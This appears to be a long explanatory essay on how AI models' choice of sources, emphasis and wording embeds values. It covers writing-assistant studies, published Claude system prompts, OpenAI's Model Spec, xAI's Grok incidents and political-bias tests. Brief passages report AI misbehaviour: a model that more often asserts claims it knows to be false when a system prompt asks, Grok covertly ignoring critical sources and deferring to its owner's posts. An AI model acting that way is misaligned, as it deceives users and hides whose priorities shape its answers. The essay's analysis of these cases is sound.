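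Help with wording could also move the writer's own views towards the model's. In 2023, Jakesch and others had people write with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), the texts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the attitudes people reported afterwards. That assistant was deliberately biased, though, and most people who want help with a letter use one that isn't.

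In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues published an experiment that tested a model with no assigned side. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's values after each one.

Only the second round involved AI. Three quarters of the participants discussed the dilemma with a model for up to ten minutes, split equally among OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The remaining quarter read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then wrote the advice themselves, and the website blocked pasting.

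The main outcome was how much weight people gave to personal values compared with social ones. The questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, so that people who rate everything highly don't appear to have different priorities. They then calculated:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

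Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, and self-transcendence covers benevolence and universalism. The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of questions about each group of values. A score above zero means that a person gives more weight to personal values than to social ones.

All four groups started with personal-focus scores slightly below zero. After the conversations, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more with ChatGPT's model than in the group that only read, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. These are moderate effects, of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Nearly all of the change came from people rating self-enhancement higher, rather than reporting that they cared less about others.

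The effect faded within minutes. The median session lasted 29 minutes, and after the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The effect could still matter if someone makes a decision or sends a letter straight after the conversation.

People who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on that round than people who read the summary, so the conversation itself may not be the cause. Thinking longer about somebody's career could by itself make achievement seem more important. Adding a group that spent the same time making notes would help to settle this.

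Participants' advice also contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But the researchers didn't score whether the advice favoured the person's own interests or the family's. The experiment therefore shows that people's stated priorities shifted briefly, but not whether the shift changed their advice.

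### Rejecting edits and asking more precisely

Writers can refuse a bad edit, and if the model changes too much, they can give it a better instruction. The experiment on student essays can fairly be criticized for leaving this out. The students never saw the models' versions, so the experiment measured only what models propose. The student whose reasoning Claude Haiku reversed might have spotted the mistake at once.

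The other experiments give less reason for confidence. The heavy users in the first study could change anything in their essays and recognised that the essays didn't sound like them, but were as satisfied as everyone else. Shahid and colleagues had a second group of 51 people write their own comments, choose or write the instructions for GPT-4, and try again as often as they wanted before submitting. The overall result combines their 102 comments with the 234 rewritten under the fixed prompt, so it can't show how much the extra control helped.

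A writer also has to notice a change before rejecting it. Three marked corrections are easy to see, but when a model returns a new version with most sentences reworded, the writer can easily miss that a word like "perhaps" is gone. Rahman and colleagues cite research on biased writing assistants in which most people didn't realise that the assistant had influenced them, and warnings didn't reduce the effect.

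More precise instructions probably help, but none of these studies tested them properly. None of the five instructions for the student essays told the model to keep the writer's position. A similar instruction, to keep the original level of certainty, helped in the experiments by Belem and colleagues but did not work reliably. Describing the writer's position to the model isn't enough either, since GPT-4 was given each commenter's position and still changed the position expressed in many of the comments.

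A writer can also ask a model for less help. The 28 people who had access to a model but wrote most of their essay themselves produced work much like that of people without one, and felt just as strongly that it was in their own voice. They too had chosen how much to use the model, so the result may partly reflect their confidence as writers. Still, it makes sense to use a model for facts and criticism and do the drafting oneself. For grammar, the councillor could ask for a list of corrections with a reason for each, and then make the changes by hand. Claude Haiku's edit swapped the drawbacks and the benefits. The list would have shown that swap as a proposed change, and few authors would accept it as a correction of grammar.

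That advice is easiest to follow for people who already write well. Second-language writers often have the most to gain from an assistant's editing, but they may find it harder to tell whether a smoother sentence still makes their point. The essay experiment on money and happiness included only native speakers, so it can't show how often second-language writers would notice a change in meaning.

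## Which of these choices do developers make on purpose?

A writer who asks for a list of corrections instead of a rewrite is overriding a model's default. Developers set some of these defaults deliberately, in system prompts and in public documents about how their models should behave. These texts cover style in detail and emphasis in less detail. They name a few helplines and databases as sources but don't rank newspapers. The clearest attempts to steer how a model uses the news came in 2025 from Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok. But Grok's oddest preference was for Musk's own posts, which nobody had asked it to favor.

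### What Anthropic tells Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for Claude's website and phone apps. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, appears in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page in the German edition of Anthropic's documentation, though the prompt itself is in English. It is several thousand words long and applies whatever the user asks for.

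Some of the prompt's instructions specify sources. When Claude suggests support for eating disorders, it should name the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, not that of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), because NEDA "has been permanently disconnected". NEDA still exists but closed its helpline in 2023, so there is a factual reason not to give its number. Choosing the replacement takes more judgment, because other American charities run helplines too. A user in Britain would need a different helpline, and the prompt doesn't mention other countries.

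The instructions on illegal drugs more plainly reflect values. Claude may explain the signs of an overdose and which combinations are dangerous, but not how much to take. It can instead refer people to dancesafe.org, tripsit.me and psychonautwiki.org. These sites try to make drug use less dangerous, on the assumption that some people will take drugs anyway. A developer who believed that such advice encourages drug use might have named an addiction clinic instead. Evidence about overdoses is relevant to this choice, but two developers could accept the same evidence and still disagree about what to tell a teenager.

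The prompt doesn't rank newspapers, journals or campaign groups, so it doesn't determine whether the councillor's briefing relies on the council, the motoring group or the road-safety charity. Such instructions may exist elsewhere. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the published texts as the "core" prompts, and they leave out the instructions for using web search. In May 2025, users extracted a fuller copy of the prompt for Claude 4, an earlier model. It included instructions to favour original sources, such as government sites and peer-reviewed papers, over aggregators, and to skip forums unless they were especially relevant. If the copy was accurate and a similar instruction is still in use, it gives Claude a reason to prefer the council's casualty table to a blog post about it.

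On emphasis, Anthropic tells Claude to work out "the most important thing to say for the audience, problem, and context" and then say it. Claude still has to judge, without guidance from the prompt, whether injuries or bus delays matter more to a councillor. But Anthropic does tell Claude to keep disclaimers and caveats brief, devote most of the response to the main answer, and give a high-level summary when explaining something unless the user asks for depth.

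These rules are sensible for someone reading on a phone, but they could reinforce a habit models already have. When the models that Trienes and colleagues tested shortened a text, they dropped statistics and study design early. An answer could follow the rules with a short caveat such as "possibly by chance" or with no caveat at all, and Anthropic hasn't published a test of which Claude tends to choose.

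Anthropic's instructions to Claude are most specific about style. Claude should be warm, and it should never swear unless the user asks for it or swears a lot, and then only sparingly. It shouldn't use formatting in friendly or emotional chats, because formatting makes a conversation feel more formal. It also shouldn't use bullet points when it declines a request, because the extra care of writing sentences "helps soften the blow". Anthropic bans the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which it says sound disingenuous from a model that is honest by default.

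Brevity comes up repeatedly in the prompt, including in the last line, which describes Claude's outputs as "reasonably concise". Where clarity and thoroughness conflict, the prompt mostly favors readers in a hurry, although Claude should go deeper if the user asks.

Anthropic's prompt leaves a large choice of style open because it doesn't mention British, Indian or any other variety of English. The variety the model uses in a letter to British residents depends on its training and on clues in the request.

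### How the rules change from version to version

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, argues that comparing prompts over time reveals product design decisions. The table compares four Claude prompts published in 2026. The first comes from Anthropic's *System Prompts*, and the two for Opus 5 come from *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page in Anthropic's Indonesian documentation.

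| Instruction | Opus 4.7, April | Opus 5, July | Fable 5.1, September | Opus 5, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names an eating-disorder helpline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names sites about illegal drugs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Names a source for children's doses | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bullet points in a report | Only if the user asks | If they help clarity | If they help clarity | If they help clarity |
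| Discouraged wording | None listed | Three words | Three words | Three words and several stock devices |
| Special rules on describing candidates | No | No | No | Yes |

In April, Anthropic instructed Claude to write reports in paragraphs, without bullet points. By September, a councillor who asked for the same report could get a list. The change wasn't based on new facts about councillors. Readers disagree about whether lists are easier to use or only look easier, and Anthropic now leaves more of that judgement to the model.

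Some of the differences probably reflect the models' habits more than a change in what the developer wants. Developers use prompts to correct habits that remain after training, so an instruction can be a clue to what the model would do without it. By 30 October, Opus 5 had instructions to avoid asides between dashes, phrases such as "worth noting" and sentences built on "not X, but Y". A company has little reason to forbid these unless its model overuses them. A missing instruction is a weaker clue, because the model may never have had the habit, training may have fixed it, or nobody at the company may have minded it.

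Anthropic describes one such correction in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the report released with the models. The models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and changes to the system prompt largely fixed the problem. Anthropic also reports in the Opus 5 card that the model handled harmful requests better with the app's system prompt than without one. These are the company's own tests and they concern safety, but they show how much a developer can change without retraining a model.

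Claude also doesn't behave the same everywhere, because the published prompts don't apply to the API, the service other companies use to build products on the model. If the councillor's assistant comes from a software firm, the assistant may have none of these rules on warmth, brevity or helplines. It will have whatever instructions the firm wrote, which could include a preference for one campaign group.

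Firms may even ask a model to make false statements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. This is a reason not to rely on a model as a safeguard against the company that deploys it.

### Helplines, medicine labels and elections

Developers are most willing to name a source when a wrong answer could hurt somebody. The most detailed example is the rule about children's doses in Opus 5's October prompt. When a user says that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child, Claude must first ask for the child's age and weight if the user has given neither. It must then search for the product's label, check it against an official copy (for instance on DailyMed, a US government database of medicine labels), and report what is on the label. If it can't find the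 label, it must not give a number from memory.

Preferring the product's label is about as well justified as a preference for a source can be. The manufacturer is responsible for the label, a small error can harm an infant, and a parent can check the answer against the bottle. But DailyMed covers products sold in the United States, and a medicine with a similar name may have a different strength in another country. The rule requires the label for the particular product, so Claude should avoid using the wrong label if it follows the rule carefully.

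A developer can also restrict the search itself. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, describes healthcare versions of OpenAI's models, released in November 2026, that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. If the model searches only that index, this is a stronger control than a line in a prompt. Whoever compiles the index then makes the value-laden choices, such as whether to include small trials or guidelines from other countries.

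Companies have made similar choices for elections. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI directed people who asked ChatGPT how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by an association of the state officials who oversee elections in many states. OpenAI sent people who asked for results to news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters, or to their local election board. Anthropic referred users to TurboVote, a service from the non-partisan organisation Democracy Works. Google had Gemini decline many election questions and suggest Google Search instead.

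These referrals are easy to defend for questions with one right answer that an official can confirm, such as where to find a polling station. They are less helpful to someone who wants to know which candidate would lower the speed limit. Google's approach also sent people from an answer with unclear sources to a page of links that Google ranks, so the choice of source depends partly on the user and partly on Google's ranking.

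*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes the company's aim as "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses" to political questions. Anthropic's prompts for Opus 5 show how it applied that aim. In July, they included general instructions to give a fair account of existing positions and offer alternative perspectives where relevant. By 30 October, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic had added a rule for questions about politicians, candidates and parties. If somebody asks who a candidate is, Claude should describe the person's background, positions and record, "favorable or not", and leave out the arguments of critics and supporters. If somebody asks whether the candidate is right, Claude should give those arguments fully and then summarise the other side in a few sentences.

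The rule prevents a common slant, in which one candidate's biography ends with a paragraph of criticism and a rival's doesn't. But a voter who doesn't know about the critics' arguments won't know to ask for them. Claude still has to choose which votes and statements to include, and in what order. Two accurate, equally long biographies of a candidate who opposed the speed limit and opened a children's hospital can give very different impressions depending on which fact comes first.

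The version dated 9 November, six days after the vote, goes further. When a person wants help deciding how to vote, Claude should organise the options around that person's priorities and report where "the groups and writers they trust have landed". It may name a candidate who fits, but not a party, and it must not fill in the whole ballot. In effect, Anthropic lets the voter rank the sources. This respects the voter's judgement, and the company doesn't have to decide which campaign groups deserve trust. But someone who trusts only the motoring group could hear mostly that group's view, though Claude should still show where each option conflicts with the voter's priorities.

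### The longer rulebooks

Anthropic also writes down its priorities in a constitution, a long document about the values it wants Claude to have, which it uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. For the councillor, that would favour "20 mph limit" over "war on motorists" or "life-saving limit". Anthropic says it rewards Claude in training for answers that reflect such values, and then reinforces those values in its system prompts.

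The constitution is much less helpful when every available term has supporters. Road-safety campaigners object to "accident", while some drivers may think "crash" implies blame. Choosing the less loaded word requires judging whose objection is reasonable.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025), the model should describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. This guidance covers both source choice and emphasis, but it doesn't list reliable sources or give a formula for deciding which views are significant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the Spec that clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

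The Model Spec is more precise about who can change a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are fixed, while others are starting points that a user or a business can override. The second group has two levels:

- A user can change tone and style without asking. If the councillor writes in short, chatty sentences, the model may reply in the same way.
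- Truthfulness and objectivity change only on an explicit instruction. If the councillor sounds annoyed with motorists, the model shouldn't start favouring evidence against them, but it can write a one-sided speech if the councillor asks for one.

OpenAI's reason is that people should be able to see when an answer takes a different factual stance. The blogger thezvi recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 edition already placed the rule "Assume an objective point of view" at the stricter level.

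The distinction is useful, but emphasis is hard to classify under it. Suppose the councillor mentions being a keen cyclist and the model opens the briefing with injuries to cyclists. The model may have adapted the format to its reader, which the looser level allows, or shifted the balance of the evidence, which the stricter level doesn't allow. The experiments on help with wording raise the same difficulty, because a model that softened a student's argument changed both the style and the position.

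OpenAI says that what counts as "helpful and safe" results from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and argues that a more intelligent model wouldn't remove the need for it. Intelligence can solve a mathematical problem, but it can't settle how much completeness to trade for brevity. When developers write the choice down, people can at least object to it and more easily tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

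OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This would rule out an instruction to hide criticism of its chief executive, for example. The promise doesn't cover slants that arise by accident in training, or instructions that other businesses write for products built on OpenAI's models.

### Grok's instructions about the news

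xAI's experience in 2025 shows what can happen when a company does put a view about the news into a prompt. In February, within days of the release of Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network that Musk owns. Its visible reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI had reversed it.

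The instruction excluded pages because of what they concluded about either man, however careful the investigation behind them. With a preference for certain publishers, a critical article in a favoured paper could still have reached the reader. A user who saw only the final answer would have had no sign that anything was missing.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders could then read the next changes soon after they appeared.

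Early in July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The first instruction covers only opinions, not reported facts, so a model has to distinguish between them. "The limit has failed", for example, could be an opinion or a summary of the casualty figures, and a model told to expect bias may treat doubtful cases as opinion.

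On 8 July, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages, some of which praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. It later blamed a separate update, saying old instructions in it had led Grok to imitate the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Because several things changed within a few days, the effect of the sentence about the media can't be isolated from this episode.

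The *New York Times* tried to measure the effect of xAI's changes in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, published in September 2025. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to different versions of Grok. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

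xAI evidently could change Grok's political answers within days, whereas training a new model can take months. But if Musk wanted a model that was further to the right on everything, the instructions didn't produce one. The effect of a general instruction about attitude depends on what the model has learned about each subject. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues told models to ignore their preconceptions about news outlets, the models' choices barely changed.

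The paper also reported a change in what Grok emphasised. On 10 July, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the response and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low fertility rates, which Musk has warned about for years.

Neither answer is factually wrong. A new first item would normally be weak evidence of interference, because the products that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested put a different item first in about a third of repeated runs. But Grok's owner, Musk, had announced the change in advance, and the new answer matched his known concerns. The most likely explanation is that xAI changed Grok's ranking on purpose. Anyone who asked that week would have been given the new priority as Grok's own assessment, and most wouldn't have seen Musk's post.

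### A preference that nobody wrote down

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that, on divisive questions, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before it answered. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requesting a one-word answer. Grok's visible steps included a search for posts from Musk's account about the conflict.

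Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to look up Musk's views. The prompt did include an instruction to look for sources that represented all sides of a controversial question. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's view when a user asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, then added an instruction that Grok's answers should come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

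The wording of the question also mattered. When a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok could compare positions without consulting Musk's posts. An auditor who used only the "one" wording would have concluded that Musk's posts had no special place among Grok's sources.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but it is still the company's account of its own product, and outsiders can't inspect the training. Training could have taught Grok to defer to Musk more directly, whether or not anyone intended it. Either way, reading the prompt would not have revealed the preference. Users found it because Grok displayed its searches. Had the product shown only the final word, the answer would have looked like any other opinion from a chatbot.

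### What outsiders can read

Companies differ in which prompts and guidelines they publish. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises Anthropic for releasing both old and current versions of its app prompts, but regrets that it doesn't do so for Claude Code and Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. In April, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products. xAI, which posts Grok's prompts, is an exception if it counts as a major laboratory. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec but not ChatGPT's system prompt, so outsiders need leaked copies to check its promise about system messages.

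Google publishes less about how Gemini should weigh sources. It tells website owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, may run several related searches for one question, and that pages only need to meet the requirements for ordinary search. This explains how a page becomes eligible, but not why Gemini would cite the charity's leaflet rather than the council's table. To find that out, a publisher has to run tests like those of Grossman and colleagues.

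Even a complete set of rules wouldn't determine how a model behaves. OpenAI admits that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a change in the text, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or miss situations that come up only in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then get a new kind of question wrong. OpenAI aims to keep the document up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. That is reasonable for a statement of goals, but it makes the document an unreliable description of what a user will get today. The company has released a set of test scenarios to track the difference.

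The public information service in Iceland had a similar gap between instructions and results. Its instructions called for reputable sources, but reviewers objected to some of the ones it used. A published instruction can show that a company meant to favour something, as with the eating-disorder helpline, but someone has to ask Claude more than once, and in more than one country, to learn whether it actually gives people that number.

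## Could a model make these choices neutrally, and who should decide?

No model can be neutral in every choice of sources, emphasis and wording, because some of these choices require a judgement of what matters. So a company that publishes its rules can't fully meet the objection that it should have built a neutral model and kept its own priorities out of it. Some judgements are still better than others, and people can state standards of fairness and check a model against them. Developers have started to test their models for political bias, though their tests mostly ignore where the information comes from. Developers, users, publishers, the public and governments each have some claim to set the standards, but none should set them alone.

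### The argument that neutrality is impossible

The argument has three premises:

1. A model that answers a question has to select something.
2. The facts don't determine the whole selection.
3. Whatever does determine it gives some things priority over others.

A model would still be selecting if it gave the councillor everything it found about the speed limit, because its search had to stop somewhere and the pages would come in some order. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. If the model won't discuss the limit, the councillor will hear mostly from whichever group can afford to print leaflets.

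The premise that facts don't settle these choices is true only of some of them, such as whether to put injuries before bus delays. Facts do settle how many injuries there were.

Even if a model chose at random to avoid applying any priorities, as one reply to the last premise proposes, somebody would have to decide what it picks from. Suppose the assistant gives every resident equal weight by picking one of the 1,000 replies to the imaginary consultation at random and opening with its subject. Journey times then come first 62% of the time and disabled access 8%. If it gives every concern equal weight instead, by picking one of the consultation's three subjects at random, each comes first a third of the time.

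Fisher and colleagues add that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since moderate views are a political position too, and that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. Both points are sound, but they don't rule out every kind of neutrality. A model could help the motoring group and the road-safety charity equally well with their leaflets without taking sides. This still gives priority to equal treatment, but both groups might accept that.

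Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. The people who rate answers in training bring their own views, and a model's word choice is partly random. Even a model that is neutral on average can therefore give a slanted answer to a particular person.

### The value-free ideal and inductive risk

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about scientists. According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in deciding what the evidence shows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) describes a version that Thomas Kuhn defended, which allows scientists to rely on epistemic values. These are values that help people find the truth, such as accuracy and consistency.

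In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't live up to the ideal of value-free science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

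A simple calculation shows where the values come in. Let p be the probability that the speed limit reduces injuries, F the harm of claiming an effect that doesn't exist, and M the harm of missing one that does. Claiming the effect is the less harmful choice on average when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real effect is four times as bad as making a false claim, any probability above 0.2 that the effect is real is enough to claim it. If a false claim is four times as bad, the probability has to be above 0.8. Two analysts who agree that the probability is 0.6 could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the data.

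In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined slides of rats' livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist classifying a borderline slide also has to consider whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse.

Richard Jeffrey defended the ideal in 1956 by arguing that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports 60% has still accepted the claim that 60% is the right figure. That is true, but an estimate that is off by a few points usually does less harm than a wrong yes or no. An assistant that reports how uncertain a finding is leaves much more of the decision to the councillor than one that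 just says the limit works.

Jeffrey's defence doesn't help much with selection. Every figure in the briefing can be accurate and consistent with the others, so accuracy and consistency can't determine which one goes first. Which figure is most informative depends on what the councillor wants to know, so telling the model to start with the most informative one doesn't settle the order either. If the councillor says "I'll support whatever prevents the most injuries per pound", the order becomes largely a factual matter. Epistemic values may then be enough to settle it, but only because the councillor has supplied the other values.

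### Some selections are still better than others

Even if every open selection involves values, some selections are worse than others by almost anyone's priorities. A supporter and an opponent of the speed limit could agree that a summary should keep "possibly by chance" if there is room. They could also agree that a care summary shouldn't leave out a diagnosis because the patient is a woman.

Other choices are better or worse for a particular purpose. For example, a briefing that opens with the cost of signs suits the finance committee better than the road-safety committee. Reasonable people will continue to disagree about the smaller group of choices that remain, such as whether child safety or disabled access should come first. A model can't prove its choice right in these cases, but it can show the reader what it put first and why.

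González Barman and colleagues also reject the idea that values always threaten objectivity. They follow Douglas, who distinguishes eight senses of objectivity and treats it as a basis for trust. One of their examples is primate research, which had mostly credited males with shaping social hierarchies. The bias became apparent only when more women entered the field and paid attention to what the females did. Researchers with different perspectives had found a factual error. Similarly, a briefing that both the motoring group and the charity have checked deserves more trust than one that neither has seen, even though both groups have strong views.

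### Approximating neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues build on this with eight techniques for approximating neutrality. The table applies them to a councillor's question about whether the town should adopt the limit.

| Technique | What would happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The councillor gets no help |
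| Avoidance | It explains what a 20 mph limit is | The councillor may be confused or frustrated |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | The answer is long, and somebody has to define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The answer can still mislead |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone much the same answer | The answer ignores what this councillor needs |
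| Reflective neutrality | It matches the councillor's own leaning | The councillor sees fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Users who know about a slant can still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | The councillor chooses among assistants with different leanings | Answers conflict, and some systems may be unsafe |

An assistant can't be neutral in every sense at once. For example, it can't give everyone the same answer and also match each person's politics, although either could count as neutral. A developer who wants to make a model "more neutral" therefore has to decide which kind of neutrality to give up.

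The right technique also depends on the kind of conversation. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative work have different standards of good communication. A residents' meeting may need every reasonable view, but a question about stopping distances doesn't, and a novelist who wants a furious speech by a motorist doesn't need it to be balanced.

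Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models used, though the models are now old. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. The researchers chose which technique suited each kind of question and call those choices subjective. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement.

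### Due weight, and whose support counts

Presenting every reasonable view doesn't settle how much space each one should get. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, articles should represent all significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence there. Editors call this due weight. A view that hardly anyone holds may get no space, so the article on the Earth doesn't offer a flat Earth as an alternative. The rule prevents what Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", where a weak view gets the same standing as a strong one.

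People can disagree about whose support should count. Wikipedia gives views due weight according to their support in reliable sources, not their popularity with the public. Suppose 90% of traffic researchers think that 20 mph limits reduce injuries, but 60% of a town's residents oppose introducing one. A 100-word summary would give 90 words to the view that the limits reduce injuries if it followed support among researchers, but 60 words to the opponents if it followed support among residents.

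Both could be appropriate, because the researchers and the residents are answering different questions. Researchers know more about whether the limit prevents injuries, but they have no special authority on how much delay is acceptable to prevent an injury. A model that confuses these questions might treat the researchers' agreement as proof that the town should adopt the limit, or the residents' opposition as evidence that limits don't work.

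Due weight also requires somebody to decide which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors argue about this on public pages and record their decisions. A model with a latent source preference makes a similar decision without leaving a record. The rule also favours people who get published. The 80 residents who wrote about dropped kerbs have probably never been published in a journal, and their local paper may not have covered them either.

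### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

A developer has to define fairness before testing whether a model treats political views fairly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines it using pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health policies. The 1,350 pairs covered 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

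Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that included instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions.

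Because Claude was also grading Claude's answers, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers as a check. The two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, but models that learned from similar text could miss the same problems. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

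A more basic problem is that calling a model "even-handed" both describes and praises it. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that tests of thick concepts can't be value-neutral, and compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests. Some intelligence researchers tried to avoid disputes over what intelligence is by defining it as a statistical factor shared by many mental tasks, but they still had to decide which tasks and uses mattered.

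Anthropic had to make a similar decision about how much each topic counts in its test. It gave every pair equal weight and acknowledges that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics that matter most to the public. Each topic has nine pairs, so a model could fail every pair on abortion, pass all the others and still score 99.3%.

This matters more as scores approach the maximum. Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error, so the result needs more support before anyone relies on it. If the test still weights every topic equally, even an accurate score of 99% could hide a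 consistent slant on one important subject.

### OpenAI's test, and a newspaper's very different result

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

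On OpenAI's measure of political bias, its o3 model scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the company says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the models' answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI applied the same measure to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias.

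That figure is so low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations in the Claude app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, 0.01% of all responses would still be less than 0.2% of the political ones. So the rarity of political questions can't fully explain the figure, and much must depend on how people word their questions and what OpenAI counts as bias.

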